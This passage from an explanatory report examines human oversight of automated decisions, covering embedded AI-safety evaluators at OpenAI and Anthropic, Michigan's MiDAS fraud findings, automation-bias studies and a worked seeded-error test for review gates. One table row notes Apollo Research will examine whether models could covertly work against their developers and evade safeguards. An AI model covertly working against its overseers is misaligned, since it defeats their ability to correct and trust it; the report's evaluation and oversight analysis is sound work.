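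In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison leaves out that bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it is doing, whereas METR can publish its findings but cannot stop a release.

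OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on ITPro's report and the assessors' announcements: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

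| Assessor | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
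| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish its findings |

Apollo's terms give it some protection against censorship. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can say so.

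The restrictions on talking to staff are more worrying. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to, and if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

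Both early disputes over release approvals became public because current or former employees talked to reporters. An employee who thinks a test was rushed may not want to tell Apollo once the company has been told about the conversation. OpenAI responded that no standards yet existed for such assessments, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

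Outside reviewers can also run out of time. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". This account comes from *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But the researchers acknowledged the problem in their own report, unlike the caseworker, who was in a similar position.

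Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports has a different weakness, which is that it starts after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and then have 30 days to comment publicly. By then, customers may have been using the models for weeks. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later.

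Published findings could still influence the next release, particularly now that states can fine developers for misleading statements. If a company claims to have followed its framework and an assessor reports otherwise, the attorney general has a reason to investigate and some initial evidence. This helps only if the assessor was able to examine the approval itself. The assessments announced at OpenAI focus on the models, tests and monitoring, so they may reveal little about how the chief executive used the results.

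## How often human checkers catch a system's errors

Few of the organisations described so far have published figures on how many of a system's mistakes their reviewers caught. Michigan's unemployment agency came closer than most because it had to re-examine nearly two years of fraud findings, some made by a computer alone and others with staff involved.

### How MiDAS found fraud

The agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared people's benefits with the wages their employers had reported and flagged apparent conflicts. If an employer reported only a quarterly total, MiDAS spread it evenly over the 13 weeks. Judge Alice Batchelder gives an example in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, 2023) of a woman who draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS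 would record her as earning $100 in every week of the quarter and treat her January benefits as improper.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. Fixed rules called "logic trees" turned her answers into a result. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the rules treated a claimant as fraudulent if she did not reply within 10 or 14 days, or if she ticked "I needed the money", even if she had also denied lying.

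Months after Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits had ended, MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, and she did not answer it. The agency demanded $7,095 in repayment and a penalty of $28,380. It could collect such debts by intercepting tax refunds and taking money from wages.

The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. That November the U.S. Department of Labor concluded that the agency had broken federal law, partly because no employee had assessed people's credibility before the agency decided that they intended to deceive.

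### The reported error rates

The best-known figure for MiDAS is an error rate of 93 per cent. It comes from a state review of 22,427 findings, which decided that 20,965 involved no fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). The Associated Press (2017) compared that rate with 44 per cent for cases with some staff involvement.

The two numbers come from different stages of the state's review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported partial results in May, and its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reported the final results that August.

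| Stage of the review | Reversed, computer alone | Reversed, staff involved |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 93% of 22,427 | – |
| May 2017 | – | 47.5% of 14,454 |
| August 2017, final | 85% of 40,195 | 44% of 22,589 |

The fairer comparison is therefore between 85 and 44 per cent. Judge Batchelder also noted that the 93 per cent figure had since come into question.

### Why the gap does not measure the value of review

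Cases with human review had roughly half the error rate, but the agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so much of the difference may come from which claimants replied. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant. Most of the automatic fraud findings that federal officials examined were based on unreturned questionnaires, and the state's re-examiners overturned every finding made on that basis.

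The staff also had little room to disagree. They could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same logic trees as the computer. An employee might only record that a questionnaire had not come back, and the rules then required a finding of fraud. In Kristen Mendyk's case, an employee opened three fraud investigations. According to the log, the computer decided them, seconds apart in some stages. An agency witness still attributed the findings to an examiner.

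Even the division into two groups is doubtful. In its final count, the agency found that the computer alone had resolved 64 per cent of the reviewed cases. But the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8 per cent of fraud findings from the period might have been fully automatic. The two figures cover slightly different sets of cases, but that cannot explain so large a gap, so the agency must have counted human involvement in different ways.

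A decision can also be reversed when the reviewer overlooked nothing. In the May 2017 results for cases with staff involvement, 72 per cent of the reversals were due to the wage averaging, which the Department of Labor had since disallowed. A careful employee following instructions would have made the same finding. Another 15 per cent followed new information from the claimant, and in 7.5 per cent the agency had received relevant information after the original decision.

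The figures also leave out every flag that an employee looked at and dismissed. Suppose one reviewer receives 100 flags, 44 of them wrong, and approves all 100. A second reviewer receives 100 flags, 85 of them wrong. She dismisses 73 of the wrong ones and approves the other 27 flags, 12 of which are wrong. A later audit would reverse 44 per cent of the approved flags in both cases, although the first reviewer caught none of the errors and the second caught 86 per cent.

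Staff involvement failed to prevent bad findings in nearly 10,000 cases, or 44 per cent of 22,589. According to the agency, most of the people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, and intent was the part of the decision that most needed human judgement.

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had proposed a design with more human review than the agency adopted. The system would recommend a decision and an examiner would check it. But like the caseworker with 240 benefit claims, an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination", though that reluctance may have been one of the few safeguards claimants had.

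The *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan records that the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, turned off the automatic findings after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Stephen Geskey, who ran the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". Employees saw the problem across many cases, where it was easier to recognise than in a single file, but the agency took almost two years to act.

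### Bauserman and Cahoo

Claimants brought a class action against Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency in state court in 2015. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* that people could seek damages from the state for violations of its constitution, with two exceptions. The parties announced a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

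Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people were sharing the money, so the average was below $6,700 before legal fees. An earlier ruling had reduced the class. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022), only people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 could take part. Separately, the agency had said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

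In the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS*, claimants sued individual officials and the contractors who had worked on MiDAS. They first alleged that people had hardly ever reviewed the findings, but as evidence emerged they argued instead that the review was cursory. The contractors argued that MiDAS had not injured the claimants because it had not decided their cases on its own. Judge David Lawson rejected this argument in December 2020. The logic trees required a finding of fraud when a claimant did not respond, so it made little difference whether an employee or the computer applied them.

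A day later, he refused to let the claimants represent about 67,000 others, because people had gone through different stages of the process and had different problems. Differences in human involvement therefore made it harder to sue as a group.

In June 2023 the appeals court ruled, two to one, that Moffett-Massey and Geskey had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. The majority did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were unconstitutional. The case against the contractors ended in January 2024, according to Muyskens (2024), *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*. The four remaining claimants accepted $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. The contractors' lawyers maintained that their clients would have won at trial.

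Michigan now prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. As worded, the ban would not have ruled out findings in which an employee applied the same logic trees to an unanswered questionnaire.

### Experiments with known errors

Researchers can avoid some of Michigan's problems by deciding in advance which recommendations are wrong and assigning them at random. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre did this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made simulated hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from one programmed to be fair.

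The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair system, their decisions showed less gender bias, but their own prejudices still influenced the results. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they lacked guidance on when to override a recommendation.

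Discrimination is especially hard to catch one case at a time. A recommendation to hire a man may look reasonable by itself, and the bias may appear only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend, in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, monitoring fairness over many decisions. A professional who sees only a handful of applicants cannot make that comparison, however much time she spends on each.

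Errors in AI advice lowered doctors' diagnostic scores in a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, even though a wrong diagnosis should be easier to spot because a doctor can check it against the patient's symptoms. The trial involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

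The scores cover all six cases, so if the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those three fell by about twice the overall gap. Training alone did not protect the doctors, who had recently learned about AI's weaknesses and could ignore the advice. But this was a small trial using written cases, whereas a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient or order another test.

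In an earlier experiment on mammograms, the most experienced radiologists caught more wrong suggestions than the least experienced but still missed over half. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 images with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, both groups rated about 80 per cent of images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent.

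In another 2023 study, Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to diagnose torn knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans, with and without AI. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites the study's finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the mistakes the clinicians made with AI assistance. The figure is a share of the clinicians' mistakes, not the share of the AI's errors that they accepted.

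AI assistance raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. They made mistakes in about 3.6 per cent of assisted diagnoses, and roughly 1.6 per cent of assisted diagnoses were wrong because of automation bias. A hospital could reasonably accept those mistakes in return for the overall improvement, as long as it did not tell patients that the clinicians would catch all of the AI's errors.

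Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

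If an organisation's software already outperforms its staff, adding an approval step may make the average decision slightly worse. The step might still be worthwhile if reviewers catch the few errors that would do most harm, but an average over all decisions cannot show whether they do.

Experiments may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because they include many errors to find. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer whose system is right 99 times out of 100 is closer to the second situation, and she also sees a recommendation indicating that nothing is wrong.

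### How often people overrule systems at work

Outside the laboratory, organisations more often know how many recommendations their staff changed than how many they should have changed. In 2014, Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change a person's profile, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported in 2015 that they had done so for 0.58 per cent of the people profiled. Researchers attributed the low rate partly to clerks' lack of time, fear of superiors and belief that the computer was objective.

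Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will, for example, commit another violent offence. The result can influence decisions about release, but staff can disagree with it. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in 2021 that staff departed from the algorithm in 3.2 per cent of cases. Prison professionals usually know far more about an inmate than the Polish clerks knew about a job seeker, which could explain some of the difference.

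Software developers must do the same task much faster. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. The company gave this as a reason to let a second AI model screen many of the actions instead.

| System | Share changed or refused | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Polish unemployment profiles | 0.58% | People profiled |
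| RisCanvi | 3.2% | Risk assessments |
| Claude Code | About 7% | Permission requests shown to users |

The rows do not rank how careful people were. A developer may refuse a harmless command because she has changed her mind about the task, and an agent may ask permission several times a minute. The Claude Code figure also excludes actions users had already allowed the agent to take without asking. Like any override rate, none of the three figures shows how many recommendations were wrong, although an error rate as low as 0.58 per cent would be surprising in the Polish system, which judged people's prospects from a short questionnaire.

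### When people did catch the errors

Some evidence points the other way. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A tool shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some scores, and the screeners did not know. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later worked out what the scores should have been and reported the results in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

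The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even for high scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to go against the recommendation. The fault created something close to an experiment in a real workplace, with experienced staff and serious consequences, so the finding is stronger than a laboratory result of the same size.

Unlike many reviewers, the screeners had information that did not depend on the score, because they heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records. The study is therefore consistent with what happened at Cigna and in the benefits office, where reviewers had almost nothing except the system's output. It does not show that the screeners caught every faulty score, or that they would have noticed a bias that the score shared with the county's records.

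### What improves a review

The Allegheny screeners could form a view before looking at the score, and several experiments have tested whether requiring this helps. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation did. Participants liked these designs least, so an employer that judges a screen by how pleasant staff find it might remove a feature that reduces this reliance.

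Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer can also make people stubborn. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Judging first makes reviewers more independent of the system, which helps mainly when their own judgement is good.

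People notice more failures when they have less other work to do. In a 1993 experiment on simulated flight tasks, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that volunteers were good at spotting automation failures when monitoring was their only job, but much worse when they had to do two other tasks at the same time, particularly if the automation had been consistently reliable. This finding is simple to apply but often unwelcome, since many organisations adopt software so that the same staff can handle more cases.

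Requiring reasons works best when checkers must give them for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer automation-related errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Being accountable for other things, such as speed, did not have the same effect. The benefits office and CSG's proposal for Michigan both require reasons only for disagreeing.

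*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) randomly varied the conditions under which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. People who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. An organisation might therefore catch more errors by letting reviewers flag a problem with one click and having someone else write up the correction. Attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance, and sceptics detected more errors.

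Feedback can counteract the false confidence that builds up when a system is usually right. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some participants experience failures of a decision aid during training. These participants later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, though still incompletely. In a 2007 follow-up to the search experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. Deployers can plant errors to give reviewers similar practice and to measure how many they catch.

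Wang and colleagues identified a range of AI outputs that was more likely to mislead the clinicians and proposed hiding those outputs, so that the clinicians would read the scans unaided. Using a statistical model of the same experiment, they estimated that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7 per cent. A hospital would need to test that estimate on new scans.

These measures deal with different problems, so a deployer that adopts one may gain little if another problem remains. Gaube and colleagues treat a reviewer's skills, the technology and the organisation as parts of one design.

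### Ben Green's argument and the replies

Ben Green drew on this kind of evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that most people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies give officials and the public false confidence in a flawed algorithm, and they let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the employee at the end of the process.

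Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all. If it relies on human oversight to make the algorithm safe, it should produce evidence that this oversight works. The public and its representatives should then review the case before the agency can go ahead. He called this a move from human oversight to "institutional oversight".

Green's first premise is well supported for reviewers who see one recommendation at a time and little else. The Allegheny study is the strongest evidence against it, because it shows that trained staff with independent information can notice faulty scores. But Green's proposal does not depend on oversight always failing. It would let Allegheny County present its evidence and would stop an agency with no evidence of its own from relying on the county's result.

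The second premise, about legitimacy, is harder to test because we would need to know whether agencies would have rejected certain algorithms if they could not have promised human review. Michigan is a poor example for Green here, since the agency automated fraud findings openly and rarely cited human review to defend them until the lawsuits. *Cahoo* is better evidence for his claim about blame, because the contractors did cite human involvement as a reason they were not responsible.

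Gaube and colleagues accept much of the diagnosis. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control and gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose dividing oversight into several layers. One person checks individual outputs, another watches for patterns across many cases and can have the system changed, and a third enforces legal duties. The Michigan staff who noticed too many fraud findings were doing the second job informally. The framework is a proposal, so it does not yet meet Green's demand for evidence.

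Another reply is that removing human review can be worse than keeping a weak form of it. Michigan now uses AI to help process food aid applications, and Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) quotes the lawyer Michele Gilman on the lessons of MiDAS for the state. She argues that false positives and false negatives make human review more important, as long as reviewers understand the system's limits and do not defer to it too much. She also insists that agency officials remain accountable and cannot blame a vendor or the AI.

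Gilman and Green would both hold the agency responsible for whether the review works, but in practice they differ on when the agency has to prove it. Under Green's proposal, Michigan would have had to show, before the food-aid system processed its first application, that its caseworkers could catch the system's errors.

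## How to test whether an approval gate works

An agency that had to produce the evidence Green wants could describe the conditions its reviewers work under or measure how many errors they catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that reviewers have had training and that the system has a stop button, but may pass a gate whose reviewers catch no errors. In an empirical test, reviewers work as usual while someone counts the errors they find and miss. This gives much better evidence, but it takes money and people who can run such studies, and the result may not apply to another office. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test when a checklist leaves doubt.

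### Six conditions for a working gate

The cases so far suggest that the checklist should cover whether the reviewer has enough time for each case, access to the file behind the recommendation, the competence to judge it and the authority to refuse it. It should also cover whether she can refuse without being penalized, and whether she records her reasons so that someone else can check them. Colorado's list of rebuttal evidence covers much of this, but not penalties for refusing.

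That condition is easy to overlook because it rarely appears in a job description. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, gives two examples. The first is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices and could in theory override them. But management set targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy, and many employees processed them without a proper review. The second is from Poland, where some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes to job seekers' profiles because they feared scrutiny from above.

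The table applies the six conditions to people who reviewed or approved decisions in these cases. "Unclear" means the public evidence is inconclusive. The Cigna row is based on internal records and the accounts of former employees, which Cigna disputes.

| Reviewer | Time | File | Competence | Authority | No penalty | Reasons on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's doctors | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
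| The NEH's acting chairman | Unclear | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Uber's fraud team | Unclear | Unclear | On paper | On paper | Unclear | No |
| Manager in the ICO's hiring example | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Signing lawyer at Butler Snow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Michigan's fraud staff | Unclear | Partly | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Polish job-centre clerks | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Unclear |
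| Robodebt staff | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Allegheny call screeners | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |

One missing condition can be enough to make a gate useless. The NEH's acting chairman recognised bad rationales but could not act on them.

The lawyer at Butler Snow, by contrast, met nearly every condition but did not look up the citations, while the Allegheny screeners noticed faulty scores despite their limited authority. The checklist can therefore identify a gate likely to fail, but it cannot show that a gate works.

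The "No penalty" column has the most gaps because companies seldom publish their targets or disciplinary records. The records that UnitedHealth must hand over may show how it treated reviewers who disagreed.

### What the official texts ask for

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public administration. Its main rule on human oversight, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is that providers (developers) must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and disregard or reverse its recommendations. If a system identifies people remotely from their biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing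 and border control.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A benefits office could argue that this lets it give one caseworker 240 claims in a morning, unless a court decides that "necessary support" includes enough time.

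Neither article applies yet. The whole Act was due to apply by August 2027, but the technical standards were late, so *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that buys a hiring tool in November 2027 and never changes it might never have to comply with either article.

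Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. In the training experiment, warnings did less than experience of failures, so awareness alone may not achieve much. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss how hard this duty will be to enforce and argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Providers can add on-screen warnings, but they don't control parts of the context such as a caseworker's quota.

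*Human review*, published by Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists controls for organisations that use AI. These include a manageable caseload for reviewers, a log of every override with the reasons for it, and a written test plan that states how many decisions the organisation will sample and what error rate it will tolerate.

| Condition | Article 14 (providers) | Article 26 (deployers) | EDPS paper | ICO controls |
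|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not mentioned | Perhaps, as "support" | Sufficient time to review | Manageable caseload |
| File | Only the system's output | Not mentioned | Relevant information | Not mentioned |
| Competence | Understands the system's limits | Competence and training | Expertise and training | Qualifications and training |
| Authority | Can reverse the output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No penalty | Not mentioned | Perhaps, as "support" | No fear of consequences | Independence |
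| Reasons | Not mentioned | System logs only | May have to explain rejections | Log of overrides with reasons |

The EDPS paper also sets a standard for results, defining meaningful oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions". This is stricter than the usual legal test, which is whether a person had real influence. A prejudiced manager who reverses good recommendations has real influence, so her decisions may count as human under data protection law even though she makes them worse. The EDPS says its paper is not a legal interpretation, and a court could hardly use the definition to classify a single decision, because improvement shows up only over many cases. But it is the better definition for an organisation deciding whether its reviewers are worth having.

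Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by its results, specifically whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Under their most demanding definition, oversight is effective when people correct the system's errors, leave its good outputs alone, and do better with the system than either would alone. To test for this, an organisation has to count the good recommendations that reviewers wrongly change or reject as well as the bad ones they catch.

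### Why the override rate is not enough

Most organisations can already calculate an override rate from their records, but the rate doesn't show what share of the system's mistakes reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers reverse 10 of 1,000 recommendations, or 1 per cent. If the system made ten mistakes and the reviewers caught them all, every final decision is right. If it made 200 mistakes and they caught ten, 190 wrong decisions took effect. The reviewers might also have reversed ten correct recommendations and caught no mistakes.

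The override rate combines three unknown quantities. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly reverse, then

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Many combinations of *e*, *d* and *f* give the same result. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed it in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS notes that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independently the officers judged.

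Override rates are more useful for comparisons. If an office assigns cases at random and one reviewer reverses 0.1 per cent while her colleagues reverse 3 per cent, her manager should find out why. The manager should also look into a sudden drop in the override rate after a software update, since it might mean that the system has improved or that its mistakes have become harder to see.

### A seeded-error test, step by step

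A seeded-error test measures *d* directly. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend tracking how many planted errors reviewers detect, how long their reviews take, and how often they override or escalate recommendations. The EDPS describes a similar test already used in airport security, Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of bags at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for checking reviewers, but does not expect every organisation to do it.

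Consider an invented office that handles 1,000 recommendations a day, of which 50 are wrong. Over several weeks the office plants 40 wrong recommendations in the queue, and its reviewers catch ten of them, or 25 per cent. They also wrongly reverse 0.5 per cent of correct recommendations. If they catch real errors as often as planted ones, an average day looks like this:

| Step | Calculation | Per day |
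|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 25% of 50 | 12.5 |
| Correct recommendations spoiled | 0.5% of 950 | 4.75 |
| Net gain | 12.5 − 4.75 | 7.75 |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 50 − 7.75 | 42.25 |

The review improves about eight decisions a day and reduces the error rate from 5 per cent to about 4.2 per cent. It meets the EDPS definition of meaningful, but most wrong recommendations still lead to wrong decisions.

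Forty planted errors are a small sample, so the 95 per cent interval, a range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well, is wide, running from about 14 to 40 per cent. At 14 per cent, the reviewers would catch seven errors a day and the net gain would be about two decisions a day. At 40 per cent, the net gain would be about 15. If the office planted 400 errors and the reviewers caught 100, the interval would narrow to between 21 and 29 per cent, and the net gain would be between six and ten decisions a day.

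The office should not use such a test to rank individual employees, because each reviewer sees too few planted errors. If a reviewer caught one of four, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her detection rate would run from about 5 to 70 per cent.

It should also spread the errors out. Planting all 40 in one day would nearly double the number of errors in the queue, and people tend to find a larger share of what they are looking for when it is common. Planting two a day for 20 working days would barely change the proportion of errors. The software must intercept each planted case after the reviewer decides, so that nobody receives a letter refusing a benefit because of a test.

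In practice, the office would not know that 50 recommendations were wrong. It could ask experienced staff to re-examine the 17 or so reversals each day. If they agreed with 12 or 13 and disagreed with the rest, the office could estimate the net gain directly. This would not show how many errors the reviewers had missed, but the office could estimate that from the share of planted errors they caught. If reviewers catch a quarter of all errors and they caught 12.5, there were probably about 50. A catch rate between 14 and 40 per cent would put the total between 31 and 88.

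The gain also depends on how accurate the system is. These reviewers spoil 4.75 correct recommendations a day, so they must catch more than 9.5 per cent of the 50 errors to do any good. If the developer improved the system until only ten recommendations a day were wrong, and the reviewers kept catching errors and spoiling correct recommendations at the same rates, they would catch 2.5 errors and spoil about five correct recommendations. The office would be better off with no review. For this team, review does more harm than good once the system's error rate falls below about 2 per cent. If an office upgrades its software after testing its gate, the review step could therefore become harmful even though the test showed that it worked.

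An office can plant an error in a test only if it knows the right answer. It can plant a benefit claim with a miscalculated income, but it may have no agreed answer about which of two good candidates to interview. Langer and colleagues raise this problem for fairness, which has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. The office could still plant cases that break a rule it has adopted, such as a rejection that relies on a candidate's age.

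### What review costs, and whether a sample would do better

If each recommendation takes three minutes to review, the office spends 50 staff hours a day on review, or about six and a half hours for each decision it improves. At €30 an hour, that is about €194 per improved decision. This would be a low price for preventing a wrongful refusal of urgent medical treatment, but a high one for correcting a photo label. The calculation also counts all errors equally. If a wrongly refused benefit does ten times as much harm as a wrongly paid one, the office should count the two separately.

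A second reviewer would add less than the first. If she worked independently, also caught a quarter of the errors, and either reviewer could reverse a recommendation, the two would catch about 44 per cent of the errors but spoil about twice as many correct recommendations as one reviewer. The net gain would rise from about eight decisions a day to about 12, while the cost doubled. Even that estimate is optimistic, because both would see the same recommendation and might well miss the same errors. The EDPS paper says that having two people judge in parallel, without knowing each other's answers, can reduce the influence of the first judgement on the second.

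The office could instead use its 50 hours to read fewer files more carefully. At 15 minutes per file, reviewers could read 200 files a day, chosen either at random or because the system was least confident about them. Suppose that this extra time lets them catch 90 per cent of the errors they see, and that they still spoil 0.5 per cent of correct recommendations. The last row of the table assumes that the 200 files with the lowest confidence contain half of all errors.

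| How the office spends 50 hours | Errors among the files read | Caught | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 files, 3 minutes each | 50 | 12.5 | 4.75 | 7.75 |
| 200 random files, 15 minutes each | 10 | 9 | 0.95 | 8.05 |
| The 200 least certain files, 15 minutes each | 25 | 22.5 | 0.9 | 21.6 |

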